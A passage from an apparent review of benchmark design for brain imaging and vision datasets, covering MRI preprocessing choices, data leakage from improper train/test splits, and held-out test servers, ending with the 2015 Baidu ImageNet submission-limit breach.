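Later work showed how much this custom affected scores. Touvron and colleagues (2019) noticed that random crops in training usually enlarge part of a photograph, so objects look bigger in training than in the standard test crop. Testing at a higher resolution than in training corrects the mismatch, and it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a popular network from 2015, by more than a percentage point without retraining. Tan and Le (2019) made resolution part of the design of their EfficientNet models, whose inputs range from 224 pixels for the smallest to 600 for the largest.

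The training recipe had a larger effect. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained ResNet-50 with longer training, stronger distortions of the training images and other changes, while keeping the 224-pixel test size. The network reached 80.4% top-1 accuracy, compared with about 75% in the original work. Comparing a new network trained with this recipe to the old published figure would therefore have credited the network with several points that came from the recipe. The custom made papers from the same few years roughly comparable, but comparisons across a decade required retraining the older networks.

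### From raw scan to model input

Software needs a structural brain scan's orientation before it can run any of the five main steps in a typical pipeline. Orientation differs between datasets. Among the scans that *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* profiles, 6,592 use a coordinate system that runs from left to right and 3,473 use its mirror image. Confusing the two swaps the left and right sides of the brain, and a person checking the images may miss the error because the halves look so alike.

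Bias-field correction removes slow changes in brightness that come from the scanner. The usual model is

$$v(x) = b(x)\,u(x)$$

where *v* is the recorded brightness at position *x*, *u* is the brightness the tissue should have, and *b* is a smooth field that varies gradually across the head. N4, the most common tool, estimates *b* and divides it out. In one tumour scan from the same review, N4 reduced the variation in brightness relative to the average from 0.207 to 0.163, and the signal-to-noise ratio barely changed. The risk is that disease can also be smooth. Swelling around a tumour may brighten a large region gradually, and a correction that is too strong will take some of it away as if the scanner had caused it.

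Skull stripping removes the skull, scalp and other tissue outside the brain, which are often bright and can mislead later steps. It can also remove part of the brain. In an otherwise successful example in the review, the tool trimmed a little of the outer edge of the cortex, which would matter for a tumour at the surface or a study of cortical thickness. Many public datasets are released already stripped, so their users can't restore the missing tissue. Often the tool isn't recorded either, so they can't repeat the step on other scans.

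Registration aligns each brain to a standard template, usually MNI152, so that a given position means roughly the same anatomical place in everyone. Rigid registration only shifts and rotates the head. Affine registration also stretches and shears it, which removes differences in overall head size. Deformable registration bends the brain locally to match the template, and can remove the differences a model is meant to detect. For example, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, and a deformable method may enlarge a shrunken hippocampus to the template's size. The information survives only if the pipeline keeps a record of how far each point moved. In the review's example, a scan with a tumour grew by 26.9% in volume during registration, and most mismatches with the template lay near the edges of the lesion and the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside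 the brain).

Resampling puts scans on a common voxel grid. Hospital scans often have thick slices, so software estimates additional slices by interpolating between neighbouring ones. One multiple sclerosis scan in the review went from 13 slices to 64. The resampled scan looks smoother, but interpolation can blur a small lesion or create false detail along its edge.

Intensity normalisation is necessary because ordinary MRI has no absolute units: a voxel value of 300 means nothing outside its own scan. The simplest method, z-scoring, subtracts the scan's mean brightness μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

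$$z = \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A large lesion changes a scan's mean and standard deviation, which changes the z-scored values of healthy tissue. Suppose healthy tissue has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. In a healthy brain, two tissues that differ by 10 units will differ by 1.0 after z-scoring. If a bright lesion with a mean of 200 and the same spread fills a tenth of the brain, the scan's mean rises to 110 and its standard deviation to about 32, and the same two healthy tissues differ by only 0.32. Other methods avoid this by scaling to normal-looking white matter, but they need to find it first.

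Preparation can also remove whole patients. *Challenges of building medical image datasets* (Fontanella, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline for CT brain scans from a stroke trial with 156 centres. It kept 5,868 of 10,659 image sets (55%). Most of the rejected sets were unsuitable for the dataset, such as duplicates in another orientation or views meant for looking at bone. But 465 failed at registration, mainly because the patient was badly positioned. People who are confused or very ill are probably harder to position, so a benchmark that drops these scans may leave out some of the hardest cases.

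The pipeline took about 250 working days to build. To limit the damage from registration, Fontanella and colleagues aligned the template to each CT scan, recorded the transformation, and left the scan on its original grid. They could then locate each brain region without interpolating the patient's image.

### Extra steps for functional MRI

Functional scans record the brain over time, so they need several additional corrections. *Open-fMIND* (Barbano, Marraffini and Wassermann, 2026) applied one pipeline to hundreds of public functional MRI datasets. The standard tool fMRIPrep first corrects for head movement, aligns the functional images with the person's structural scan and moves them to the template. If a dataset includes the necessary details, fMRIPrep also corrects for slices recorded at slightly different moments and for distortions in the magnetic field.

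The team then averaged the signal within brain regions, using 52 maps of the brain, and cleaned the resulting time series. They subtracted the part of the signal that could be predicted from 26 measures of head movement and non-brain signal, dropped any volume during which the head moved more than half a millimetre, and kept only fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz. This also removes real brain activity that coincides with head movement or fluctuates faster than once every ten seconds.

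The choice of map also changes the data. Researchers often summarize a functional scan as a table of correlations between the map's regions. In Barbano and colleagues' data, tables from coarser and finer versions of the same map agreed closely (median correlation 0.94), while tables from different families of maps agreed less (0.79). The pipeline also lost subjects, because fMRIPrep failed on 2,637 of the 14,016 whose data the team retrieved.

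A small preprocessing choice can decide whether a model works at all. In functional MRI, the signal of interest is a fluctuation of only 1–2% in image brightness. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) normally z-scored each location over time, which removes its constant brightness, and each volume over space. With both steps, their model identified which of 21 mental tasks a person was doing from 16 seconds of scanning with 98.8% accuracy. Without them, accuracy fell to 16.1%, slightly worse than always guessing the most common task. The model could still identify a person's sex 79% of the time, since static anatomy is enough for that, so the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in a benchmark that tested only sex classification.

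### How much preparation is enough

Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the structural steps in *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough*. They took 20,000 brain scans from many sources, prepared them in eight ways, and pretrained the same network on each version with two training objectives: MAE, in which the model reconstructs hidden parts of the scan, and JEPA, in which it predicts an internal description of those parts.

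| Level | Steps | Seconds per scan | Cost relative to P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Cropping or padding | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| P1 | P0 and a common spatial format | 3.40 | 0.70 |
| P2 | P1 and intensity normalisation | 4.87 | 1.00 |
| P3 | P2 and bias-field correction | 60.07 | 12.33 |
| P4 | P2 and skull stripping | 31.94 | 6.56 |
| P5 | P2 and affine registration | 6.69 | 1.37 |
| P6 | P2 and deformable registration | 178.54 | 36.66 |
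| P7 | P2, bias-field correction, skull stripping and affine registration | 89.12 | 18.30 |

At these speeds, preparing all 20,000 scans one after another would take about 27 hours at P2 and 41 days at P6. Training at P0 and P1 collapsed within the first pass through the data, so some intensity normalisation was necessary, at least for this network and training recipe.

Preprocessing beyond P2 improved results little. Pang and colleagues tested the pretrained models on four tasks: predicting a genetic mutation in brain tumours, detecting cognitive impairment, estimating age and outlining tumours. They expressed each score relative to the best level's score and averaged over the tasks. Choosing the best level for each task instead of P2 improved this average by 3.4 percentage points for MAE and 1.8 for JEPA. These gains are probably overestimates, because the best of several noisy results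 tends to be best partly by chance. Only one of 24 comparisons between P2 and the best level remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, bias-field correction reduced the average error of age estimates from 2.98 to 2.76.

Cognitive impairment was the main exception. With JEPA, AUROC rose from 0.676 at P2 to 0.753 at P7. The gain was large, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.21, and the task had only 235 samples. The tumour-outlining task was a weaker test of preprocessing because its organisers had already standardised the images.

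Heavy preprocessing makes scans from different places only partly comparable. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* applied skull stripping, bias-field correction, registration and normalisation to two sets of scans from healthy people. A network trained on ImageNet then turned one slice from each scan into 1,024 numbers, and 859 of them still differed significantly between the two sets. The comparison used 179 scans and didn't separate scanner effects from differences between the people.

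After Barbano and colleagues processed functional MRI scans from 268 datasets with a single pipeline, a simple classifier could identify which dataset a scan came from with 60.3% accuracy, compared with 0.37% by chance. The datasets differed in both task and scanner, so the classifier may have recognized either. Lahner, Deb and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *MOSAIC*. They reprocessed eight functional MRI datasets on vision from the beginning with one pipeline, and the data were about as reliable as the original versions or more so. One person had taken part in two of the studies, on different scanners with different settings, and that person's responses from both formed a single cluster, apart from everyone else's. This result comes from only one volunteer, but it suggests that after a common pipeline, differences between people can be much larger than any effect of the site.

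Uniform preprocessing gives everyone the same starting point, but it doesn't reliably remove the differences between hospitals' data. A benchmark still needs the balance of sites and diagnoses described in the previous section.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

The best-known evidence that analytic choices matter comes from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study. Its dataset paper, *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, describes scans of 108 people who decided whether to accept gambles that could win or lose them money. The organisers released both the raw scans and versions preprocessed with fMRIPrep. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* explains that 70 teams then tested the same nine hypotheses, each about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the gambles.

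Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published the results in 2020. No two teams used the same workflow. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so the conclusion depended on which team did the analysis. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

The details don't support the idea that one shared pipeline would have produced agreement. Many teams used the fMRIPrep version, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found no significant effect of teams using it instead of preparing the data themselves. Smoother maps were more likely to give significant results, and the choice of analysis software and statistical correction also mattered. These choices mostly come after the steps that fMRIPrep performs. The teams' maps were also often similar before each team applied a threshold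 and decided what counted as activity in the region.

The commentary *The Failure of Blobology* argues that the yes-or-no format created some of the disagreement. This seems right, because two teams with nearly the same map can fall on different sides of a threshold. Agreement can also be higher than in this study. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compared 38 analyses of the same data from fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen with light through the scalp. At least 80% of the analyses agreed on five of the seven hypotheses.

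The study supports fixing every step of a benchmark, from data to score. Cityscapes and ImageNet did much of this by collecting predictions and scoring them centrally, so entrants couldn't choose a threshold for success after seeing their results.

### The case for one pipeline, and against it

The main argument for a common pipeline is that it makes comparisons fair. If two entries prepare the data differently, a difference in their scores could come from either the preparation or the model. The GoogLeNet and Cityscapes results show that the effect of preparation is often as large as the gap between models. The benchmark is meant to compare models, so everyone should receive the same prepared data. A common pipeline also makes it easier to take part, since few machine-learning groups will spend 250 days processing stroke scans before they can enter.

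Most critics would accept the facts about scores and dispute the claim that preparation isn't part of what the benchmark compares. They can also dispute an assumption that the argument leaves unstated, that a common pipeline treats all methods alike. Pang and colleagues' results on cognitive impairment give a direct test. They took the models pretrained on lightly prepared data (P2) and heavily prepared data (P7) and scored both on each kind of data. These are the AUROC figures for JEPA:

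| Model's pretraining data | Scored on P2 data | Scored on P7 data |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 0.676 | 0.729 |
| P7 | 0.638 | 0.753 |

An organiser who released only P2 data would have ranked the first model higher, and one who released only P7 data would have ranked the second higher, although each would have given all their entrants identical scans. The same reversal appeared with MAE. The gaps are small for 235 samples, but they show how a shared pipeline can favour the method designed around it.

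Fixing the preprocessing is harder when models need different kinds of input. The functional MRI model BrainLM takes a time series for each brain region, while SwiFT takes whole three-dimensional volumes, so SwiFT can't be entered if the organisers release only region averages. Tao and colleagues applied the same general preprocessing for both models, then converted the result separately for each, and did not count the conversion as preprocessing. This is a sensible compromise, but the shared steps can still favour some models. They included smoothing that blurs detail over about 6 millimetres, which probably does little harm to a model that averages over regions anyway but may do more to one designed to use fine detail.

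Lane and colleagues tested how the choice of input affects accuracy by training the same kind of network on three versions of the data: 400 region averages, flattened maps of the cortex with about 77,000 pixels, and cortical volumes with about 132,000 voxels. Volumes were best at predicting age group, with 53.4% accuracy compared with 44.2% for region averages. Flat maps were best at identifying what kind of object a person was looking at. Region averages predicted sex with 71.2% accuracy, while the other two exceeded 86%. The team found no reliable difference between the three on four diagnostic datasets. A benchmark that provided only region averages would have hidden the advantages of the other two, though perhaps not for diagnosis, where these datasets are too small to tell.

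The two groups that compared such models handled preprocessing differently. Lane and colleagues processed most datasets with the same version of fMRIPrep and supplied the output in both cortical-surface and volume formats. They acknowledge that they did not reproduce the noise removal that particular models expect. Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, instead gave each published model the preprocessing it requires, and kept the subject split and final classifier the same for all. Every model then runs as its designers intended, but each score reflects both the model and its preprocessing. Ye and colleagues' own model had the best average, and the design can't show how much of its lead came from its preprocessing.

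Preparing the data is a large part of nnU-Net, a segmentation system that Isensee and colleagues published in 2021. It combines a fairly ordinary network with a set of rules for adapting to a new dataset. It first measures the training scans' sizes, voxel spacing and type, and the range of brightness inside the labelled structures. From these it chooses a common voxel spacing, usually the median, and a normalisation method. CT has absolute units, so nnU-Net clips and scales CT scans with values from the whole training set, while it z-scores MRI scans one at a time. It then chooses how large a block of the scan to process at once, given the memory available, and adjusts the network's depth to match. Finally, it trains two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions and picks the best one or combination by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the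 rest).

nnU-Net beat most specialised methods on 23 public datasets without manual tuning. If its designers had had to use a fixed voxel spacing and normalisation on all of them, they could not have shown that good preprocessing rules can matter more than a new network. nnU-Net can still run on data that organisers have already preprocessed, but fewer of its rules then apply, and its advantage over methods without such rules may shrink.

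Whether preprocessing counts as part of the method therefore depends on the question. A researcher comparing network designs should hold preprocessing constant, but a hospital choosing the best system for its scans should let each system use its own preprocessing, because the hospital will use the whole system.

### Raw and prepared versions together

Organisers can support more than one question by releasing data in more than one form. Cityscapes offered both 16-bit and 8-bit images, the gambling study offered raw and prepared scans, and Barbano and colleagues released their time series before and after cleaning. The uncleaned version comes with a file of head-movement and other noise measurements, so users can clean it with different settings.

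Such a release works because cleaning and averaging don't interfere with each other. Suppose *X* is a table of brain signals with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel. Removing the predictable noise multiplies it on the left by a matrix *R*, and averaging voxels into regions multiplies it on the right by a matrix *P*. Then

$$(RX)P = R(XP)$$

so a user who cleans the region averages gets the same result as one who cleaned every voxel first. But nobody can recover the voxels from the averages, so SwiFT would still need another version. Organisers who release an intermediate version should stop before the steps that users can't reverse.

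The Cityscapes organisers corrected for the camera and let entrants decide how much detail to discard. The equivalent in brain imaging would be to standardise the orientation and correct for head movement and distortion, then offer registration, skull stripping, region averages and normalisation as defaults that entrants may replace. Bias-field correction is a borderline case because it corrects for the scanner but can make a lesion fainter, so it is safer as a default than as a requirement.

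The leaderboard could then have two tracks, one for entries that use the prepared data unchanged and one for entries with their own preparation, much as PASCAL VOC separated entrants by their training data. Running a strong baseline in both tracks would show how much the choice of preparation affects scores on that dataset. In the prepared track, organisers could also score each model under two or three pipelines, as in multiverse analysis, which treats several pipelines as equally valid. If the order of the models changes, as it did between P2 and P7, a single ranking would be misleading.

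In segmentation, organisers should compare predictions with the reference labels on the original grid, as Cityscapes did with full-size images. Otherwise, entrants who shrink the scans will face an easier test. Privacy also limits how raw the released scans can be, because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a structural head scan. Organisers usually have to remove the face before release, and they should use the same tool for every scan and publish its name and version.

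## Curated splits and leakage

In a random split, organisers assign a benchmark's images to training, validation and test data at random. In a curated split, they follow a rule, such as keeping all pictures from one town together, and publish the resulting lists so that every group uses the same ones. Cross-validation has no permanent test data. A researcher divides the images into, say, five groups called folds, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, repeats until every fold has been the test data once, and averages the five scores.

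The choice of split matters because some images are related. Two photographs of the same street share buildings and parked cars, so a model trained on one is likely to do better on the other. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model or its developers before the test. The score then no longer estimates how the model will do on new images.

### Cities and photographs

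Cordts and colleagues split Cityscapes by city rather than at random, so no test image shows a city that appears in training. They also balanced the training, validation and test sets (2,975, 500 and 1,525 images) so that each has equal shares of images from large, medium and small cities; from the west, centre and east of the region; from its north, centre and south; and from the beginning, middle and end of the year.

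The team then checked the balance by training a network on the 500 validation images. They scored it on the whole test set and on eight subsets at the extremes, such as the images from the largest cities or the most easterly ones. The scores varied by less than 1.5 percentage points, except by time of year. The network did 3.8 points better on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason, and tested this using the outside temperature recorded by the car. The network did 4.5 points better on cold days and 0.9 points worse on warm ones.

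If the test images had all come from autumn, most scores would probably have been several points higher, and the ranking could have changed. Networks that the team trained specifically for cold or warm conditions improved on test images of the same kind but not on the balanced test set. Entrants who specialised in the weather of an unbalanced test set would therefore have had an advantage.

ImageNet's organisers split their newly collected images at random, with 50 validation and 100 test images per class, as Russakovsky and colleagues describe. This was reasonable because most photographs on the web are unrelated. A training picture of a whippet helps a model recognise whippets in general, which the benchmark is meant to measure, but it rarely helps with one particular test picture. Some pairs probably show the same dog or come from the same photographer, but they are unlikely to affect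 an average over 100,000 images much.

### Why a patient must stay in one part

Medical datasets often contain many images of each person, and the images are closely related. Suppose a dataset has 200 patients, half of them with a disease, and each patient's scan has 100 slices. A researcher assigns 80% of the 20,000 slices at random to training and the rest to testing. On average, a patient has 80 slices in the training data and 20 in the test data. The chance that a particular patient has no training slices at all is about

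$$0.2^{100} \approx 10^{-70}$$

so in practice every test patient is also a training patient. Neighbouring slices of a head look nearly identical, and all 100 slices from one patient have the same diagnosis. A model could get a nearly perfect score by recognising each head and recalling its diagnosis, without learning anything about the disease, and would have to guess for patient 201.

Splitting by patient puts 160 people in training and 40 in testing. The test set still has 4,000 slices, but they come from people who are not in the training set. Splitting scans at random can cause leakage even with few images per person. If each patient had two scans from different visits, a random 80/20 split of scans would leave about four in five test scans with the same patient's other scan in the training data.

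Sometimes data should be split by a unit other than the person. *Model validation in machine learning*, a 2026 guide for biomedical researchers, lists families, pairs of eyes and recording devices among the groups that may need to stay in the same split. It defines leakage by the model's intended use, so a step is unsafe if it gives the model information that would not be available before a real prediction.

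*LibriBrain* (2025) contains over 50 hours of recordings from one volunteer, made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. The dataset is for decoding speech from that volunteer's brain, so it can't be split by person, and the same volunteer has to be in both the training and test data. *LibriBrain* cites ImageNet's standard split as a precedent. All its held-out data comes from a separate day, because recordings from a single session can share incidental features that help a model.

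In vision studies, the data may need to be split by picture. Lahner and colleagues pooled eight functional MRI datasets, and some pictures were in one dataset's training data and another's test data. Merging the original splits would have meant training models on test pictures, so the team first resolved these direct conflicts. They then used a model of human similarity judgements to remove training pictures that were too similar to a test picture. They set the threshold at the average similarity between the first and last frames of the three-second videos in one dataset, and treated any two pictures more alike than that as duplicates.

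Sixteen people each took part in two of the eight studies, and Lahner and colleagues count them as 32 subjects. This is harmless when testing whether a model can predict a known person's response to a new picture. In a benchmark that tests models on new people, it could put the same person in both the training and test sets, which is the same mistake as splitting slices from one person's scan between them.

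### How much leakage inflates scores

Leakage has been especially common in research on Alzheimer's disease. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 32 studies that trained such networks on structural MRI. They found clear leakage in six and could not rule it out in another ten, because the papers explained too little. They traced the problem to four causes:

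- Some studies split by slice or by visit, which put the same person in both training and test data.
- Some split too late, for example after making altered copies of each scan to enlarge the dataset, so copies of one scan could land on both sides.
- Some started from a network trained on a related task whose training data may have included people from the new test set.
- Some had no separate test set, and used the same people to choose settings and to report the result.

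Wen and colleagues then measured the effect of splitting by slice. They trained a slice-based network to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. When they split the data by person, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) was 0.79 after training on each person's first scan and 0.74 when they added later scans. When they split by slice, it was a perfect 1.00.

Leakage also changes which method looks best. In the review, three slice-based studies with possible leakage reported accuracies of 96% to 100%, among the highest. In Wen and colleagues' own comparison, with a split by person, the slice-based network did worse than networks that used the whole scan (0.85) or only the region around the hippocampus (0.88). A support vector machine, a much older and simpler method, also reached 0.88. A method that cuts each person into many samples gains the most from a careless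 split, so a leaderboard with leakage would favour it.

A later review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025), suggests the same pattern. It sorted 44 studies by risk of leakage. The 27 that confirmed splitting their data by person reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, while the six at high risk reported 95% to 99%. The studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but in one study that tried both kinds of split, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% with the proper one.

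Young and colleagues found that high-risk methods fell from 66.7% of studies in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, although the earlier period had only three studies. The practice hasn't disappeared. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, published in 2026, includes a selective table of earlier work in which every study that sorted scans into four stages of disease split them by slice. Sometimes researchers can't split by person. *Nested Continual Learning with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Progressive Alzheimer's Disease Classification* used a public collection of MRI slices that has no verified subject identifiers, so nobody can tell which slices belong to the same person. Organisers who release slices or short recordings need to include a code for each person.

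In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced several kinds of leakage. They used functional MRI to measure the strength of connections between brain regions, then used these measurements to predict each person's age, score on a reasoning test and attention problems. The table gives results for one of their four datasets, with 424 to 605 young people. The first row shows the correlation between predicted and actual values without leakage, and the other rows show how much each kind of leakage changed it.

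| Analysis | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Choosing connections using everyone's data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Duplicating 20% of the people | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Separating family members | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Adjusting for covariates using everyone's data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Leakage had the largest effect when people in the test set were included in choosing connections. The model used only the 5% of connections most closely related to the outcome. With thousands of connections, some will match the outcome by chance in any group of people, so including the test set favors connections that happen to match there too. This turned a useless prediction of attention problems into an apparently moderate one, with a correlation of 0.48. It barely changed the prediction of age, which was already good.

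Covariate adjustment removes the influence of other facts about a person. Doing it on the training and test sets together lowered the scores, so leakage can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Splitting families between the two sets made little difference, probably because most people had no relatives in the dataset. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only twins, 563 pairs from another dataset, the correlation rose by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two outcomes. Keeping families together takes little effort, so organisers should still do it.

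Similar failures occur outside brain imaging. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) examined models for Parkinson's disease. Splitting voice data by recording rather than by person raised AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20. A model that tracked disease severity from home recordings seemed modestly useful when the data were split by recording, but for new patients it was no better than predicting the average.

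A good split also has to be kept when others reuse the dataset. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) discusses a 2019 challenge on detecting leukaemia in images of blood cells. Entrants got modest scores, but later papers that split the images at random reported nearly perfect ones, and leakage between patients may explain part of the gap. A newcomer comparing the published scores could conclude that the later methods were far better.

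### Holding out whole hospitals

Splitting data by person estimates how well a model will perform on new patients at the hospitals that supplied the training data. Leave-site-out testing estimates how well it will perform at a new hospital. Researchers train on all hospitals except one, test on that one, and repeat this for each hospital. The two estimates can differ because scanners and patients differ between hospitals, as described in the section on controlled heterogeneity.

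A hospital that trains a model on its own patients, for use on the same scanners, needs a split by person, while a company that wants to sell the model to other hospitals needs leave-site-out results. Cityscapes is closer to the second case, since its test cities are all new to the model. But the same camera recorded every city, whereas a new hospital usually has both new patients and a new scanner.

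In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited a system for diagnosing autism that had a reported accuracy of 0.999. Most of that accuracy came from two questionnaire datasets in which the label was whether the sum of the answers passed a threshold, so a model could calculate it exactly from the answers. The system had also used data from the held-out hospital to choose which version of the model to keep. Removing the questionnaires cut balanced accuracy by 0.362, and after the researchers had fixed all five leaks they found, the best remaining system scored 0.632.

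They then ran leave-site-out tests on functional MRI scans of 871 people from 17 sites of ABIDE. A graph neural network, which treats brain regions as connected points, had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.679 for a support vector machine. The support vector machine did better at 13 sites, and the network did worse than chance at two of the 17.

One of the five leaks is debatable. The scanner correction, like ComBat, relies on each site's average and spread, which most studies calculate from all the data, including the held-out site's scans. The calculation uses no diagnoses, but Ubaida and colleagues count it as leakage because those scans would not be available when a model is first used at a new hospital. This leak raised AUROC by 0.031 for a random forest and made no difference to the graph network. That gap is as large as many reported differences between methods.

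The correction would be legitimate if the hospital could supply a batch of unlabelled scans before using the model. Organisers should therefore state whether entrants may use unlabelled scans from the test hospitals. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that this kind of correction had almost no effect, but they did not hold out whole sites, so the training data already contained scans from the scanners used for the test participants.

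Leave-site-out testing has practical limits. Small sites give noisy scores, and AUROC can't be calculated at a site with only patients or only controls. The method also requires training the model once per site, though Ubaida and colleagues' full set of experiments took about an hour on one GPU. A benchmark can avoid the repeated training by setting aside a fixed group of whole hospitals for testing, as Cityscapes did with cities, and balancing that group by size, region and scanner.

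### ADNI's standard lists

Brain imaging has had a curated split since 2013, when Wyman, Harvey and colleagues published *Standardization of analysis sets for reporting results from ADNI MRI data*. They complained that every published study of methods for measuring brain volume with ADNI scans had used a different subset of the scans, so results could differ because of the choice of people. They published five standard lists of scans that had passed quality control, ranging from everyone's first visit to the visits of people who had completed three years. The lists that cover several visits leave out 42 people whose scanner changed during the study.

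ADNI's statisticians also split the 818 participants in its first phase into a training set (40%) and a test set (60%), and assigned them to ten folds for cross-validation. They balanced the groups by diagnosis, age and the types of scan each person received. Wyman and colleagues asked researchers who used a different set of participants to publish the participants' identifiers, and to report scans on which their software failed, since a method that failed on half the scans could otherwise look better than one that processed them all.

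The field seems to have made limited use of the lists. Wen and colleagues reviewed work up to January 2019 and still found that most studies were not comparable, partly because they had selected different participants. For their own experiments, they drew a new test set of 100 patients and 100 healthy people from ADNI. One reason was that they used 1,455 participants, many more than the 818 on the lists. Another was that they excluded people whose diagnosis had changed in ways that made it less reliable, while the standard lists keep each person's original diagnosis.

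The 40% training share may also have discouraged researchers, since it provides only about 330 people across three diagnoses. Wyman and colleagues planned yearly updates to the lists for the study's later phases, but the ADNI page that offers the standard collections in 2026 has them only for the first phase. Using the lists was always voluntary, since ADNI gave researchers the diagnoses along with the scans. Cityscapes entrants, by contrast, had to use the official test images because only the organisers had the labels.

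### One split or several in small datasets

A fixed split makes comparisons fair, but they are very noisy when it contains few people. *MambaKAN*, a system for diagnosing stages of Alzheimer's disease from functional MRI, follows most of the good practices described here. It splits 174 people by person, publishes the lists, and combines the predictions from 54 overlapping windows of each scan into one answer per person. But testing on a fifth of the 79 people in the comparison between Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls means testing on only about 16, so each person changes the accuracy by about six points. Others can use the published split to repeat the test exactly, but their results will also depend on which people happened to be chosen for it.

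Such small test sets are typical. *Feeding the machine* (Cwiek, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 250 studies that used resting-state functional MRI to predict clinical conditions. Only 44 had a test set held out until the end, and half of those test sets had 39 people or fewer.

When a study has so few participants, researchers can also choose a favourable split, deliberately or not. *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (2026), a study of early Parkinson's disease with 40 people, made several random splits by person and selected the one with the best test result. It presents that result as an optimistic upper limit, but a less careful study could report it as its main finding. A published split prevents researchers from choosing one by its test result.

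Cross-validation uses the data more fully. With five folds, all 79 people in the *MambaKAN* comparison would be tested once, and each would change the accuracy by only about 1.3 percentage points. But everyone needs the labels, so the organisers can't keep them secret. Researchers also tend to adjust a method until its cross-validation score improves. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite an experiment by Skocik and colleagues in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance scores on random data. In Cwiek and colleagues' review, accuracy on separate test sets averaged about 13% lower than accuracy from cross-validation.

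A held-out test set and cross-validation work well together. Wen and colleagues set aside their ADNI test set at the start and did not use it until the end of peer review. They chose between models by five-fold cross-validation on the remaining participants, with the same folds in every experiment. Benchmark organizers could likewise publish their folds and withhold the test diagnoses.

A fixed split needs enough people for both the training and test sets. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend at least several hundred test samples, and ideally thousands, which a dataset of 174 people can't provide. Its organisers would do better to publish folds for cross-validation, keeping all data from each person and family in the same fold. They could then add a separate test set once other hospitals can contribute patients.

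## Hidden test answers and repeated use

A published split specifies which images are for testing, but it doesn't stop anyone from looking at their labels. The organisers of ImageNet and Cityscapes therefore kept the test labels private and scored entrants' predictions on their own evaluation servers, as PASCAL VOC had done. This prevents entrants from training on the test labels or leaving out difficult images.

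Each score still reveals a little information about the hidden labels. Someone who submits 200 slightly different models and keeps the best has used those labels to choose a model. This is called adaptive overfitting, where scores rise because researchers chose their methods by repeatedly checking scores on the same test set.

### The server and the 2015 breach

ImageNet's organisers published the test labels from the first competition, in 2010, but have kept the rest secret, as Russakovsky and colleagues explain. Between competitions, they let each team submit to their server twice a week. Cityscapes has a similar server, where researchers register, upload their results and receive a ranking, according to its *Benchmark Suite* page. The Technical University of Munich's server has a stricter policy, given on its *Register* page, which allows one test of the final system and blocks any update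 for two weeks.

In June 2015 the ImageNet organisers announced that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had made at least 200 submissions from at least 30 accounts between late November and mid-May (ImageNet, 2015). The limit for that period was just under 50. The team had reported a top-5 error of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015).

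Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points, or about 220 of the 100,000 test images. An error rate near 4.6% on that many images has a standard deviation of about 0.07 points from chance alone. If 200 equally good models made independent mistakes, the luckiest would beat its true error rate by about 0.18 points, most of the lead. Variants of one network share most of their mistakes, so the gain from picking the luckiest was probably smaller. The organisers also objected that the team could have used the test results to decide what to work on next.

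The ImageNet organisers ruled that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the team not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised for a "mistake". The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu later dismissed a member of the team and said that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the submission limit.

Most researchers did not need the server. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that most papers developed and tested their models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which have public labels. Anyone could test on these images as often as they liked, and many of the best-known ImageNet scores come from them, so if repeated use ruins a benchmark, it should have ruined ImageNet.

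### How far a score can drift

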